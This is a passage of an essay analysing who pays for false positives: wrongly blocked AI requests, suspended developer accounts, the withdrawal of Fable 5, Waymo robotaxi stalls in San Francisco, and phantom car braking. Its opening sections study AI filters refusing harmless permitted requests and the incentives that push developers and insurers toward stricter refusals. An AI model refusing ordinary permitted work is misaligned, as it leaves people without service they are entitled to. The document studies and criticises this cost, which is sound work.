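If the filter blocks a music publisher's own lyrics, neither Microsoft's commitment nor the usual warranties compensate the publisher. An uptime guarantee gives customers a credit when a service fails to respond, but a refusal counts as a response. Azure reports a blocked prompt as a bad request from the customer, not as a service fault. Customers who test unfinished products get even less protection. Under Microsoft's *M365 Copilot API Terms*, the preview version comes "as-is", with no performance guarantee or uptime agreement.

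A deployer that pays Microsoft to set up an agent and its filters could still have no warranty claim if the agent then refuses half the deployer's customers. Under Microsoft's standard terms, a customer has 90 days to complain about careless work by its consultants, and Microsoft will redo the work or refund the price. Since August 2026, however, those terms have given no warranty on what the consultants deliver, even when the customer paid for it.

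For physical danger, the customer indemnifies Microsoft instead. Microsoft's terms require customers to design their products so that an error or interruption in the service doesn't reduce people's safety below a reasonable level. If a customer uses the service where a failure could kill or injure someone, it must pay Microsoft's losses from any resulting claim, with no cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. A hospital whose software stops because of a false positive would bear its own losses and might have to cover Microsoft's too. This lowers Microsoft's share of the harm from both kinds of error, at least when the customer can pay.

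Warranty theory offers several possible reasons why nobody promises to pay for wrongful blocks. Priest argued that manufacturers are poor insurers of losses that vary greatly between customers, because they can't easily charge each customer according to its risk. A wrongful block may cost one deployer a few cents and another a major contract. If both paid the same price for a warranty, the first deployer would subsidize the second.

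Spence's work suggests another reason. According to Wehrt, Spence found that a competitive market will offer no warranty when buyers underestimate how often a product fails and don't mind risk. A deployer that expects ten wrongful blocks a month won't pay for a warranty priced for a thousand. Copyright claims may be the opposite case, since a frightened customer can easily overestimate the chance of a lawsuit and value the indemnity at more than it costs Microsoft.

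Cash payments would also invite abuse. Chapman and Meurer describe a "party dress" problem, in which a customer wears a dress once and returns it for a refund. If Microsoft paid 50 cents for each wrongful block and a request cost a tenth of a cent, somebody would write a program to send harmless requests that sound alarming. A replacement avoids this because it is worth little to someone who never wanted the product. Anthropic's credit for retrying a blocked request on another model comes closest to a replacement warranty.

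### Insurance for AI that performs badly

A deployer that can't get a warranty from the developer may be able to buy insurance. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, mainly by backing guarantees that AI companies give their customers. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

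Whether such a policy would pay for false positives depends on what it measures. Suppose a policy pays if a filter's overall accuracy falls below 95 percent. Of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the filter misses 200 of them. If it also blocks 1 percent of the harmless requests, its accuracy is about 98.8 percent. If an update causes it to block 4 percent of harmless requests, wrongful blocks rise from 990 to 3,960, but accuracy is still about 95.8 percent and the insurer pays nothing. A deployer worried about refusals would need a policy with a limit on the false positive rate itself and an agreed definition of a harmless request.

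Even then, insurance would suit a sudden jump in wrongful blocks better than the ordinary monthly loss. A deployer that reliably loses $500 a month would pay $500 a month in premiums for full cover, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

Insurers usually want to examine a system before they cover it. Armilla assesses the model first, and AIUC's standard requires technical testing as well as written policies. Insurance can make a firm more careful if the insurer can observe how careful it is, as Shavell found for compulsory insurance. But an insurer that pays for lawsuits and not for refusals has the same incentive to favor refusals as a developer in that position, so it may want the deployer it covers to make its filters even stricter.

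## Suspended accounts and withdrawn models: who bears the cost of a shutdown

Someone whose request is wrongly blocked usually loses a few cents or a few minutes. When a developer suspends a customer's account or withdraws a model, everyone who depends on it loses the service at once, including people who never asked for anything dangerous. Some can lose their income for as long as the shutdown lasts.

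### Losing an account because of one user

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added a safety check that covers a deployer's whole organization. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier sorts requests by risk, and enforcement currently targets suspicious biology and chemistry requests. If a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the deployer loses access to the model. A deployer that thinks a cybersecurity suspension was a mistake can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access before the seven days are up.

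A deployer can therefore lose its service because of what its users type. A commenter in the forum thread *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* complained that OpenAI should refuse those users instead of shutting off the business that serves them.

As with cybersecurity suspensions, OpenAI's solution is an identifier for each end user, which lets it block one person instead of the whole organization. Its *Safety best practices* recommends a scrambled version of the username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. Deployers don't have to use identifiers.

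A hypothetical homework-help company has 10,000 subscribers and earns $1 of profit a day from each. In any year, there is a 20 percent chance that a subscriber will send enough dangerous requests to trigger a block. The block suspends the whole company for seven days unless its requests include subscriber identifiers, in which case the company loses only that subscriber.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
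|---|---|---|
| People who lose the service | 10,000 | 1 |
| Company's loss from a block | $70,000 | $365 (a year's profit from one subscriber) |
| Expected loss per year | $14,000 | $73 |
| Most it would pay to halve the risk | $7,000 | about $37 |

Identifiers save the company almost $14,000 a year and protect 9,999 innocent subscribers. They also remove nearly all of the company's financial incentive to screen its users, although a dangerous user could still harm third parties as much as before. OpenAI preserves some of that incentive by warning that the whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations. It also asks deployers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

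Identifiers also make blocking cheaper for OpenAI, which loses almost no revenue when it blocks one person but loses the revenue from 10,000 people's requests when it suspends the company. OpenAI says it blocks an individual only when it has high confidence of a violation, but also that it can't currently unblock an identifier. A biology student blocked by mistake could lose access to the product permanently, unless the company issued a new identifier, which would look like the evasion OpenAI asks it to prevent.

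OpenAI can also respond more mildly by delaying an answer while it runs more checks. If the request passes, the user loses only a little time.

### Suspension clauses and uptime guarantees

Developers' standard contracts make the customer bear most of the loss from a suspension. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets the company suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's users is breaking its usage policy, and excludes liability for the resulting losses. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which governs business use of Grok, has a similar exclusion. The table compares both contracts with the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025.

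| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | SpaceXSI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suspending | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice; may ask the customer to remove the user first | At least two business days to fix the problem, with exceptions for urgent or repeated cases |
| Customer's lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except for gross negligence and a few other cases | Excluded for suspensions |
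| General cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

OpenAI also agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem. SpaceXSI's customers must still pay fees that fall due during a suspension, and the company can make them reimburse its costs before it restores access. Its cap on damages doesn't limit the liability of customers who break its usage policy, so a deployer could lose its service and then owe SpaceXSI more than a year's fees.

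Some business customers pay for an uptime guarantee, with credits for downtime. OpenAI's API Scale Tier offers 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A seven-day suspension would reduce that month's uptime to about 77 percent, unless the customer's agreement excludes it. AWS's agreement for Bedrock excludes downtime caused by AWS suspending a customer under its contract or by events outside AWS's reasonable control. Anthropic's standard commercial terms provide the service "as available", with no promise that it will be uninterrupted.

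These exclusions are reasonable in that a developer that owed customers their lost profits might hesitate to suspend an account during a real attack. But they also mean that a developer loses little more than a customer's fees when it suspends the wrong one, so it has less reason to investigate carefully or restore access quickly.

### What customers lost when Fable 5 disappeared

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer shutting down a model that customers were already using. The US government's order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic was effectively in the same position as a deployer without identifiers. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

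In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologized to customers and said its other models would stay available. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14. To get the refund, they had to cancel by June 20 and lose the paid plan's other benefits.

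*Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that some users had to request a refund through support because they hadn't received the email offering one. Many who had paid $220 could recover only half. People who had subscribed through Apple had to apply to Apple because Anthropic couldn't refund them.

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic included it in paid plans only through July 7, for up to half a subscriber's weekly usage. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this was less than the company had first offered. After a backlash, Anthropic extended the period to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026).

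Businesses' losses are less well documented. Customers paying by the token were not charged for Fable 5 while it was unavailable, but Anthropic's suspension clause excludes liability for the work they lost. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described a software workflow that stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because the safeguards and access terms had changed.

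Individual suspensions can also lead to refunds. In *None-US Claude users*, a Claude subscriber, Amir6, reported that Anthropic suspended their account on June 17 on suspicion of breaking its rules on supported countries, and refunded their credits and monthly fee. But a refund covers only the price of the service, which can be much less than it was worth to someone who used it for work.

### Legal duties to stop

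Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers, while a recall also stops existing customers from using it.

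The provider must tell deployers what it has done. If the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate and inform the authorities. A deployer that sees such a threat must suspend its own use. A provider or deployer that fails in these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

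The provider pays for the repair, but the Act doesn't require it to compensate deployers for losing the use of the system. If an employer can't use its applicant-ranking software for a month, it has to pay people to read the applications, and it bears that cost unless its contract or national law lets it recover the money. The fine gives the provider a reason not to delay the repair, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

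California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to the largest AI models. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would have had to describe in its safety plan the conditions for a full shutdown. When shutting a model down, it would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

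That last clause required the developer to consider losses to third parties, such as households whose electricity company relied on the model, but not to pay for them. Developers would have paid to build the shutdown mechanism, and the bill gave customers no compensation when a developer used it. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

### Why a costly shutdown comes late

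Shutting down a whole model hurts honest users even if the danger is real, whereas blocking one request hurts an honest user only if the request was harmless. A shutdown is worthwhile when p × H exceeds K, where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm per day that a shutdown would prevent if the danger is real, and K is the total loss per day from shutting down.

Suppose the harm, H, would be $100 million, and a day offline would cost $5 million, K, of which the developer would lose $1 million in sales and its customers would lose $4 million. The model should go offline once the chance of real danger passes 5 percent. A developer that would bear 10 percent of the harm waits until the chance reaches 10 percent. If the law also made it compensate its customers, it would wait until the chance reached 50 percent.

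If new evidence raises the chance by five percentage points a day, the developer that owes no compensation acts one day late, while the one that must compensate its customers acts nine days late. Those nine days add $180 million to the expected loss. A duty to compensate customers can therefore increase the danger by delaying a shutdown, because the developer would have to pay if it chose to stop.

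Several other pressures favor delay. The loss from a shutdown is immediate and easy to measure, but nobody sees a disaster that it prevents, so the decision may look like an overreaction. Waiting one more day for better evidence also tends to seem to do little harm. Sometimes waiting is right, such as when a test due tomorrow will settle the question, but people can make the same argument every day.

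Stopping is easier before customers depend on the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI gave up sales, but no deployer had to rebuild a product and no subscriber needed a refund.

The Fable 5 order shows the opposite problem. The US government lost little when the model went offline, and it acted three days after the release. Anthropic said the order contained no details of the security concern and that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. That is Anthropic's side of the dispute. Still, an authority that would take much of the blame for an attack and loses almost nothing from a shutdown has good reason to act on weak evidence.

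### Compensation, partial shutdowns and backups

A fund could compensate customers without giving the developer a reason to delay a shutdown. The developer would pay into it regularly, whether or not a shutdown occurred. In the example, the developer would again act at 10 percent, and customers would recover their $4 million a day. Ordinary insurance would work less well if the insurer raised the premium after every shutdown, because the developer would then still pay for its decision.

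A fund wouldn't discourage needless shutdowns. One solution would be to make whoever ordered the shutdown repay the fund if an independent review found that they had no reasonable basis for it. This would do little to deter someone who had good evidence, as long as they trusted the reviewers not to judge them with hindsight. The fund should also exclude deployers suspended for failing to control their own users, since paying them would weaken their reason to screen those users.

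I think staged shutdowns are the most promising remedy, because they make early action cheaper for everyone.

A developer could first switch off the riskiest feature, then stop accepting new customers, and withdraw the model only if the evidence got worse. Suppose disabling code execution would remove 80 percent of the danger and cost everyone combined $500,000 a day, and the developer $100,000. Disabling it is worthwhile overall once the chance of real danger passes about 0.6 percent. The developer would do it at 1.25 percent, a much lower chance than it would need to withdraw the whole model.

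A partial shutdown works only if the developer can separate the dangerous uses from the rest, which Anthropic could not do by nationality. It may also be too slow against an attack that takes minutes. But an abrupt stop can also be dangerous, as when a robotaxi halts in traffic. Shutting down in stages would give a hospital or power company time to switch to an alternative.

Backup models reduce a deployer's losses during a shutdown. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, described the June shutdown as a warning to businesses to plan for such interruptions. A deployer that loses $10,000 a day without its model would lose $190,000 in a 19-day shutdown. If a backup costs $20,000 a year to test and maintain and can do all the work, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above about 11 percent.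 If it can do only half the work, the chance has to be twice as high.

The backup also has to remain available when the first model is stopped, whatever the cause. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would essentially halt all new frontier releases. A foreign business that keeps a second American model in reserve could lose both to similar export orders. A backup from a different country or an open-weight model on the deployer's own machines would avoid that, though it may be less capable.

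Developers have reasons both to encourage and to discourage backups. If customers can switch easily, a shutdown does less damage, so it makes sense to order one sooner. But customers who switch to a competitor may not come back, so the developer loses more from a shutdown and has another reason to delay it. A developer would rather have customers fall back on one of its older models, as Anthropic's customers did in June, even when a competitor's model would do the job better.

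## Waymo's stopped cars in San Francisco: costs that fall on other road users

When a robotaxi stops in the road because its software can't determine a safe move, most of the loss can fall on strangers, such as the drivers and bus passengers stuck behind it. This differs from an AI filter blocking a harmless request, where most of the loss falls on a customer, who can complain or leave. On one Saturday in December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stalled about 1,600 times in San Francisco.

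### Who pays when a robotaxi stops

Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program driverless cars to stop and request help from a remote worker when the software's confidence is low. The worker gives guidance, and the car continues by itself. If that fails, Waymo sends roadside staff or a tow truck. Firefighters who need the car out of the way first try hand signals, then talk to the company through a speaker on the car, and sometimes have to move it themselves.

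A stop is a false positive if the car could have continued safely. Suppose such a stop lasts five minutes on a busy street, and everyone's time is worth $20 an hour.

| Who loses | What they lose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The remote worker's time and the car's earnings | $2.00 |
| Passenger | Five minutes | $1.67 |
| 20 people stuck behind | Five minutes each | $33.33 |
| Someone waiting for an ambulance or fire engine | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay that does $30,000 of harm | $3.00 |

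The stop costs $40 in total, of which Waymo bears 5 percent. Suppose that wrongly going on would cause a crash costing $1 million, and that Waymo would bear 80 percent of that through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. By the threshold formula, the car should stop when the chance of a crash exceeds about 1 in 25,000. If Waymo counted only its own losses, it would make the car stop when the chance exceeds about 1 in 400,000. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected total cost of going on is $10, compared with $40 for stopping, so the car should go on. But Waymo would expect to lose $8 by going on and only $2 by stopping.

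People stuck behind a stopped Waymo can't easily make the company pay for their lost time, because they have no contract with it and each has lost too little to sue over.

Waymo does pay when it has to retrieve a car, but not always the full cost. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reported that the company pays outside helpers about $20 to close a door. Waymo doesn't tell them exactly where the car is, and one operator described searching for between ten minutes and an hour.

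### The power cut of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same afternoon, and the requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

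A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If they send 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. The threshold formula treats the loss from a false positive as fixed, but in San Francisco each extra stop lengthened the wait for other cars. A rule that is sensible for a small fleet could therefore be bad for a large one, even if each car is just as likely to be wrong.

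KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio when city supervisors asked about it at a March hearing.

The best public record of the outage is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the agency that runs the city's streets and its Muni transit system. It combines city records with three figures that Waymo disclosed voluntarily:

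- 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. KQED and SFCTA both described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this was the number of stoppages.
- In 96 percent of the stoppages the car eventually drove on, which leaves about 64 that may have needed someone to retrieve it.

Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and first responders had done so twice, which fits that total. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

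The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is one long stoppage for every four or five crossings, although some of the stopped cars were probably stuck behind other traffic rather than waiting for an answer.

### What the stops did to the city

Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a Muni vehicle, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a crew on its way to a working fire, and a third was in the way at the substation fire that had started the outage.

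Waymo's emergency line for first responders was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers lost this time while 911 calls were running about 40 percent above average.

SFMTA acknowledged that its records were a poor measure of the stops' effect. Staff busy with the emergency left many incidents out, and the agency couldn't always separate delays caused by stopped cars from those caused by the outage. Waymo blamed the city-wide gridlock mainly on the dark signals, which is plausible, since hundreds of junctions without lights would have jammed traffic even without the stopped cars.

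The lost time is hard to price because the length of each stoppage is confidential. If the 1,593 stoppages averaged ten minutes and each held up 20 people whose time was worth $20 an hour, the delays cost about $106,000, less than the publicity might suggest. A single 40-minute ambulance delay could easily do more harm than all the ordinary delays together, but the filing doesn't include what happened to the patient.

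Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the cars began having trouble, and called the episode an "operational management failure", not a fault in the driving software. The suspension didn't clear the streets immediately, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., while Waymo was still parking its cars and returning them to their depots.

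### What Waymo changed, and what went wrong again

Three days after the outage, Waymo announced a software update that tells its cars when there is a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars receiving this message "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also improved its staffing for large incidents, gave its emergency-line staff more training and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. It wouldn't tell the supervisors how many staff it had added.

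No regulator had ordered the update, so Waymo evidently bore some of the harm itself. It lost an evening's business and had to apologize at a public hearing. But these were consequences of a conspicuous failure, in which many cars stopped at once. The same number of stops spread over a year would have delayed just as many people and might never have made the news.

The update also dealt only with power cuts. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped Muni shuttles. This time the cars had struggled with crowds and heavy traffic. Sam Gebler, who leads the local firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Stanford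 CIS, a law and technology center, had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in December too. It pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

### Earlier reports from the Fire Department

San Francisco firefighters were complaining about robotaxis long before the outage. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reported at least 39 incidents in the first months of 2023, when both Waymo and Cruise were operating in the city. Mission Local (2023) put the total at 55 by August 8, with most recorded since May. The fire department filed these as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when it renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". In one case described by The Frisc, a Waymo stopped on a narrow street and a fire vehicle on a medical call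 had to back up and go around the block, which took four minutes.

More recently, *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), from the local advocacy group GrowSF, cited a count of at least 31 reports between April 2025 and late July 2026. That looks like a big improvement, especially since robotaxi trips in the city had grown from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025).

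The counts are too rough to prove it, though. They include only incidents that a firefighter found time to report, and Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025, so outsiders can't calculate a current rate. The reports also mix two opposite errors. Some describe cars that stopped when they should have moved, while others describe cars that drove through emergency tape toward fallen electrical wires. A more cautious car would less often drive into danger but would probably stop more often when it should move.

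### Waymo's defense

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record. At the March hearing, it reported 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. By November, it was reporting 95 percent fewer across all its cities, over more than 270 million miles, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). If stopping when in doubt contributes even a little to that record, it may be worth a lot of delay. At $1 million a crash, the $106,000 of ordinary delay in December would have been justified if the stops prevented one such crash for every nine or ten outages of that size.

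But the crash record reflects everything about how the cars drive, including that they are never drunk or tired, so it doesn't show how much the stops contribute to safety. The 7,000 dark signals that the cars crossed safely also don't show that the confirmation checks were unnecessary, because the cars may have crossed some of them only after a worker's confirmation.

The argument is also a better reason for stopping the cars than for keeping them stopped so long. Any safety benefit of a confirmation check comes from the worker's answer, and is the same whether that answer takes ten seconds or ten minutes. More remote workers would have reduced the delay without making any car take more risks. Waymo would have had to pay those workers, while most of the time saved would have gone to other people.

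### Why crashes count for more than delays

In a report it approved nearly three months before the outage, SFCTA similarly warned that operators "may not fully internalize" the costs that poor performance imposes on the public. Federal reporting rules contribute to this problem by requiring companies to report collisions but not unplanned stops or obstruction of first responders.

Operators have also lost permits for dangerous driving but kept them after blocking traffic. In August 2023, with 55 Fire Department reports on file, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise and Waymo offer paid rides throughout the city without restrictions. That October, a Cruise car struck, dragged and pinned a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permits for driverless cars.

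Much the same thing happened in 2026. On August 14, six weeks after the July 4 jam, the CPUC approved a request from Waymo (CPUC, 2026), and Focal News reported that the company received approval that month to explore routes into the East and North Bay. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo responded by pausing freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

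The DMV had good reason to act, since construction workers could have been killed. But the order raises Waymo's share of the cost of misses without changing its share of the cost of stops. According to the threshold formula, this should make its cars stop more often, unless Waymo also gets better at recognizing construction zones. The DMV has made that improvement a condition of lifting the ban, which should help.

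### California's new rules

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to Waymo when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a risk of injury. The memo mentions no fine. Repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions" up to losing a permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

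A fine might not add much. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that even several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens after the violation. The notices are also less suited to stopped cars, since California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as a response to moving violations, and a car waiting for a remote worker may not have committed one.

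Two other rules that took effect on the same day deal with obstruction more directly. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order them to clear an area. A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of an order, and if they stay, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. These rules would have addressed the worst of what happened in December if the cars had been able to move. Because a stalled car can't leave, a company that expects such orders has a reason to employ enough remote workers to keep its cars moving.

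There appears to be no public count of the notices or clearance orders issued since July. The rules had been in force for three days when Waymos blocked the streets around the fireworks. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed similar emergency-response rules for the whole country.

### Putting a price on a stop

San Francisco already fines Waymo for some badly placed stops. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reported that Waymo received 8,309 tickets for illegal parking between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, an average of $115 each. If robotaxi trips in the city had stayed at their December 2024 level, the fines would come to about 13 cents per trip. Waymo received about as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so the fines don't seem to have discouraged it much.

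However, charging $115 for every safety stop could be a mistake. In the five-minute example, Waymo would then lose $117 by stopping, so its cars would keep driving unless the chance of a crash exceeded about 1 in 6,800, nearly four times the acceptable risk if everyone's losses counted. A $30 charge would lower Waymo's threshold to that acceptable level. In practice, a charge per minute of blocked road, higher on busy streets and ambulance routes, would come closer to that level than a flat charge, and would also reward Waymo for responding to stopped cars faster.

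SFCTA has proposed using permits instead. Under its plan, a company would start with a small fleet and limited hours, and could expand only if it met standards for crashes, unplanned stops and obstruction of first responders. This would give a company that cares more about growth than about fines a stronger reason to meet the standards. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, but the city can't make those decisions. State regulators hadn't adopted the proposal when SFCTA approved it in September 2025.

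Either approach would require data on the length and location of each stop. Waymo reports details of its stoppages to the CPUC but claims they are confidential, so San Francisco still can't see how long the cars blocked its streets in December.

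## Automatic emergency brakes and table-saw brakes: false triggers in older products

Some cars and table saws have had automatic brakes for many years, and these brakes sometimes trigger when there is no danger. A car may brake hard for a shadow, and a saw's brake may fire when the blade cuts wet wood. US law can make the carmaker repair a dangerous brake for free, which gives it a reason to make the brake slow to act. A saw's owner usually pays well over $100 each time the brake fires, and so has a reason to switch it off or never buy one.

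### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, and often radar, to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool data, reported in 2025 that AEB cut crashes into the car ahead by 46 percent in models from 2015 to 2017, and by 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. AEB cut crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9 percent.

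A false trigger is dangerous mainly because the car behind may hit the one that brakes. If the carmaker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, finds a safety defect, the carmaker must notify owners and repair the cars free of charge, generally for 15 years after the first sale. Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in 2019 because they could brake for obstacles that weren't there. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update gave some of them a similar fault, and fixed them over the internet within days.

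NHTSA's larger investigations have produced less.

| Cars investigated | Number of cars | Reports | Alleged crashes | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V | About 3 million | 1,294 or 2,876 | 47 | Upgraded in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026, no recall |

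NHTSA opened an investigation into unintended automatic braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs in 2022, citing 278 complaints (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). Two years later, it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can seek a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints by then, while AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reported 1,294 complaints and 112 injuries. No recall appears to have followed, nearly five years after the case opened.

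According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), many Insight and Passport owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Honda told the regulator that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. Until somebody establishes a defect, these owners keep a car that may brake for no reason. If another driver runs into the back of it, US law usually presumes that driver to be at fault, so the loss may fall on that driver's insurer rather than on Honda.

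The Tesla case concerned braking under cruise control, which is separate from AEB. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because the hazard was low, though it did not rule out a defect.

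The law makes a carmaker pay for false triggers only when they are dangerous enough. Tesla had about one report of false braking for every 27 cars, but it didn't have to recall them. Similarly, ChatGPT's users usually can't sue over a refusal that only wastes their time.

### How the carmaker responds

Tesla still fixed much of the problem. It released two software updates in February and March 2022, around the time the investigation opened. Complaints to the regulator fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of that fall may reflect fading publicity, since complaints had risen whenever the problem was in the news. But three complaints in half a year is very few for 695,000 cars, and the updates probably helped.

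Tesla may also have caused some of the false positives by changing its hardware. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Leaving out the radar saves Tesla money on every car, while drivers experience most of the needless braking.

Most of what false braking costs a carmaker depends on whether it recalls the cars. If repairing a car at a dealership costs $100, recalling 3 million Hondas would cost $300 million, or about $104,000 for each of the 2,876 complaints. Without a recall, Honda loses little more than staff time and some goodwill. A carmaker in this position has good reason to keep false positives below the level that would lead to a recall, and to argue that the braking is normal. A carmaker that can send repairs over the internet has much less to lose by acting early.

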